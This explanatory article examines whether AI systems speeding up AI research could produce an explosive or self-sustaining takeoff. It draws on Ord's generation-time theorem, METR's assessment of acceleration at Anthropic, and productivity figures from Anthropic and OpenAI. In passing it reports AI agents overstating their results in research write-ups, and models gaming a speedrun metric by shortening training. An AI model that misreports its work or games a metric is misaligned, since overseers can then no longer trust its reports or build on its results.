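Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method, which shows how the figure could be that low. Older estimates suggest that one more point of capability has roughly the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. The effect on all research is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Companies don't publish that share. If it were 10 percent, each point would add 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, the same range that Naam's figure implies. If companies came to spend half their research budgets this way, each point would add 7.5 to 15 percent.

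Naam also argues that progress shows no sign of accelerating and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion, because each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

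The most direct challenge to Naam comes from METR. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

A loop can speed up research without sustaining itself. If it is half as strong as it needs to be, an outside contribution that improves algorithms by 1 percent leads to a further gain of 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but it keeps accelerating only if the outside contributions do. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak would make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster in the long run. If METR is right about Anthropic, the loop there seems stronger, at roughly 40 percent of the necessary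 strength.

The comparison is rough, because a powerful new tool can speed researchers up more at first than it does in the long run. Sceptics also object that Anthropic removed much of the data from METR's public report, and that the company's spending on computing power has grown faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding therefore counts against Naam's claim that nothing is accelerating, but it doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself.

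The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem within about three years. If he is right, the loop could strengthen suddenly, and calculations like Naam's would give little warning because they measure the loop as it is now.

Revenue could also help sustain the loop, since better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this effect adds to that of the software loop. If the software loop had 60 percent of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration and the economic loop had 50 percent, the two together would be enough. But the acceleration would then depend on how fast companies could get new chips, so it wouldn't be a takeoff from better algorithms alone.

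### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

In the Jones model, efficiency improves continuously, and each small gain immediately helps produce the next. Real AI developers work in rounds, in which they find improvements, build them into a new system and then put that system to work. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, and he shows that a model with rounds behaves very differently.

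The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now think twice as fast and finish the second doubling in one year, the third in half a year, and so on. The total time is:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many rounds fit into four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

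Ord's theorem says exactly when this can happen. Capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds, added together, grow without limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays bounded even after infinitely many rounds. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and together they raise capability past any level.

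If every round takes at least a month, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are. The same is true if the generation time shrinks to zero too slowly. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. More than 12,000 rounds would finish in the first 10 years, but the times add up to infinity, so there is no date by which all the rounds are over.

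In the table of doubling times, when *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the sixteenth takes about a day and the forty-ninth about a second. Efficiency reaches infinity only because the model has no lower limit on the time AI researchers take to find an improvement, build it in and benefit from it. Shorter doubling times alone would not be enough, because efficiency could also double faster if each round brought a larger gain, without rounds getting any shorter.

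### Very fast growth that stays finite

Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement are already short, since an AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds. But these are only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and rewriting them would probably stop helping if the model itself never changed. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and inventing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades.

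If no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Computer speed then stays finite at the end of the fourth year, when it is 64 times its starting value. With a doubling every month after that, it reaches about 262,000 times its starting value by the end of the fifth year. If the shortest possible round were six months instead, speed would only quadruple each year.

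Growth can even accelerate indefinitely without reaching infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on. It never becomes infinite, but it rises about 310-fold in the first year.

By contrast, growth that does reach infinity can be slow for a very long time. Suppose an AI starts with a score of 100 and gains 1/*n* points in round *n*, which takes 1/*n*^1.01 years. Both of Ord's conditions hold, so its score becomes infinite after about a century, but after 50 years it has gained only about 69 points. For people trying to respond to a hard takeoff, how much AI improves in the next year matters far more than whether its growth would eventually reach infinity.

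Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system runs between failures. If an AI became completely reliable at a fixed set of tasks, the time between failures would be infinite, but the AI might be no better at anything else. Unlimited algorithmic efficiency would be far more useful, though Ord doubts it would make AI good at every kind of intellectual work, especially work whose quality a program can't check.

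Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. It levels off as AI approaches some limit, which could be well below the greatest intelligence physically possible. This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by about the same percentage. If the gains shrank from round to round, growth would slow sooner.

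No measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth reaches infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a loop can pass their threshold for a while and then weaken, for example because AI has improved one part of training as far as it can. Ord would treat a strong loop as evidence for an explosion, but would also track whether the loop is getting stronger and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times for the main stages of training.

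AI progress could be too fast for society to handle even if it stopped accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

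## What AI systems now contribute to AI research

Until recently, outsiders had little more than anecdotes about how much AI adds to AI research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish internal figures, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data. People still disagree about what the evidence shows. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the beginnings of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see people using new tools. Which view is right depends largely on whether AI only carries out people's ideas faster or also finds new algorithms.

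### Algorithms that AI systems have found

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms. A person supplies a program to improve and a way to score it automatically. Google's language model Gemini proposes changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then includes some of the best in Gemini's next prompt. This evolutionary search doesn't change code at random, because Gemini has learned from a great deal of human code which changes are likely to help.

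AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made them 23 percent faster on average but cut Gemini's total training time by just 1 percent, because they took up only about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so AI was speeding up its own development, but the gain was tiny. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, researchers normally gain 1 percent about every three days.

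AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity and a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method.

More recent models have made larger gains. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of running its models by 20 percent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. If the saving comes entirely from using less computing power, the same chips can immediately run 25 percent more copies of an AI researcher.

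Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not imply a 52-fold gain in real training.

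These are mostly improvements in how well a program uses the hardware. Contests with small models give some evidence about new training methods. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models work on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps. The starting program took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up other people's solutions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the others. But no model produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones.

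*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in image recognition. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Unlike them, Claude Fable added ideas to a stronger existing solution. So newer models seem to be doing more than simple tuning, at least when a training run is short enough to repeat many times.

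### How much of the engineering AI does

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Code review has also become a bottleneck, since people still do part of it.

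In a METR note from July 2026, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding. If coding now took no time at all, and each project still needed the same amount of code, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and would write twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that each project involves more code than before. If the extra code is useful, a standard economic formula gives:

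increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Here 0.5 is the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa found a more than twofold increase in every model he tried, even if AI helped only with code, though he notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before AI agents wrote code. If agents write three lines where a person would write one, useful code has grown by a factor of only 2.7, and the formula gives a 1.6-fold increase.

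The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported has similar problems. It is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people, and Anthropic itself expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange for every technical employee being able to do four hours of work in one, including thinking and meetings. The post considers this very unlikely. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

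OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often AI agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely with the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

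| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents did best at monitoring or explaining something and worst at building it. They scored surprisingly low on code that runs finished models, given that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve this kind of software. But helping an engineer is easier than doing the whole job unaided, and a tool that succeeds a quarter of the time can still be valuable if someone can quickly spot the failures.

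OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount and 30 percent of its computing power. The headcount answer implies that six people with agents get as much done as ten without, so agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but staff had to compare agents with something they would miss, which may be why this estimate is so much lower than Anthropic's fourfold figure.

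### Who has the ideas

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

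This matches how researchers use the agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI data showing that, from January to August 2026, researchers gave agents more work at every stage of research, but agents still rarely did high-level planning.

Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. The increase is evidence that the models' judgement improved, but the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement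 than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was good, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

Anthropic has also had agents carry out a whole research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from 0 percent, if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 percent, if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

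Epoch AI got a very different result from a similar challenge, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself using its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both models' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully match it.

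The two tests used different human benchmarks. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week, while Epoch AI compared the agents it tested with a method that had already proved good enough to publish. Most new training methods fail, so a typical researcher with the same budget might not have achieved much more than 15 percent. Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far, but the result is still strong evidence that these models could not reliably make such inventions on demand. The exaggerated write-ups are also a serious problem, because if agents report successes that aren't real, a person has to check their work or later agents will build on mistakes.

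Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that other scientists had investigated but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original scientists rejected both papers for failures elsewhere in the research. In open-ended work like this, agents have no score they can use to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle the question, or when to abandon an approach and start again. Two papers are a very small sample, and later models might do better.

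### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, looks at results instead of activity. METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 staff interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment's conclusions at length.

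METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR estimated that the speedup was about twofold, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had previously reported a speedup of 1.7 times, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

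METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup is harder to assess. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

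An earlier acceleration shows why it is difficult to attribute faster progress to AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. AI agents could do very little research then, so a change in how people train models can apparently almost double the pace by itself. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and attributes most of the speedup to AI only by October 2026.

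Readers can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and it criticised Anthropic, saying the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Both facts make METR's judgement more credible, but readers would still need the data to verify it.

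METR names other weaknesses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, chips or new algorithms would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the conclusion.

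OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17 percent higher, even though its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. This is a reason not to assume that every laboratory that uses agents heavily will double its pace. It doesn't refute METR, because the two periods overlap and OpenAI and Epoch AI calculate their indexes separately.

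### Which measures bear on the loop

Code is only one input to research, and a laboratory could write eight times as much of it while waiting just as long for its experiments to finish. Success rates are hard to interpret for a different reason: they depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers assign harder work as agents improve, the success rate could stay flat while agents contribute more. The rate could also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn which tasks agents do well. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures.

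Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research as a whole. Faster growth in capabilities is better evidence of this than the amount of code AI writes or the number of tasks it completes, because the feedback loop is supposed to produce better models. But capabilities also grow when companies add chips or people have good ideas, so only the growth that AI caused counts towards the loop's strength.

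Measures of AI's contribution can differ greatly. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while the company's progress had only doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but both figures could be right. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12), or about 2. Even if AI did that 55 percent instantly, the speedup would be only 2.2, so Anthropic would have to speed up the other 45 percent to go much faster.

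It matters whether AI can discover new algorithms as well as speed up existing code. A 10 percent efficiency gain helps the self-improvement loop equally whether it comes from faster code or a new training method. But code stops getting faster once it makes full use of the hardware, and if new ideas still have to come from people, the loop can't run much faster than people come up with them.

Anthropic argues that this limit is less important than it seems, since breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is the kind of work Claude does best. However, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in training efficiency since 2012 to just two changes, one of them the Transformer. If that pattern holds, an AI that can do everything except find the next big idea would speed up the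 work between breakthroughs but might not make the breakthroughs come much sooner. It might still help indirectly by letting people test many more of their own ideas.

A company could measure the loop more directly by tracking how much its algorithms improve each year on a fixed amount of computing power, and estimating how much of the improvement would have happened without AI. It could also take agents away from randomly chosen teams for a few months and compare their progress with everyone else's. That might be difficult. METR started a new experiment on programmers' productivity in August 2025, but reported the following February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more and more programmers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI.
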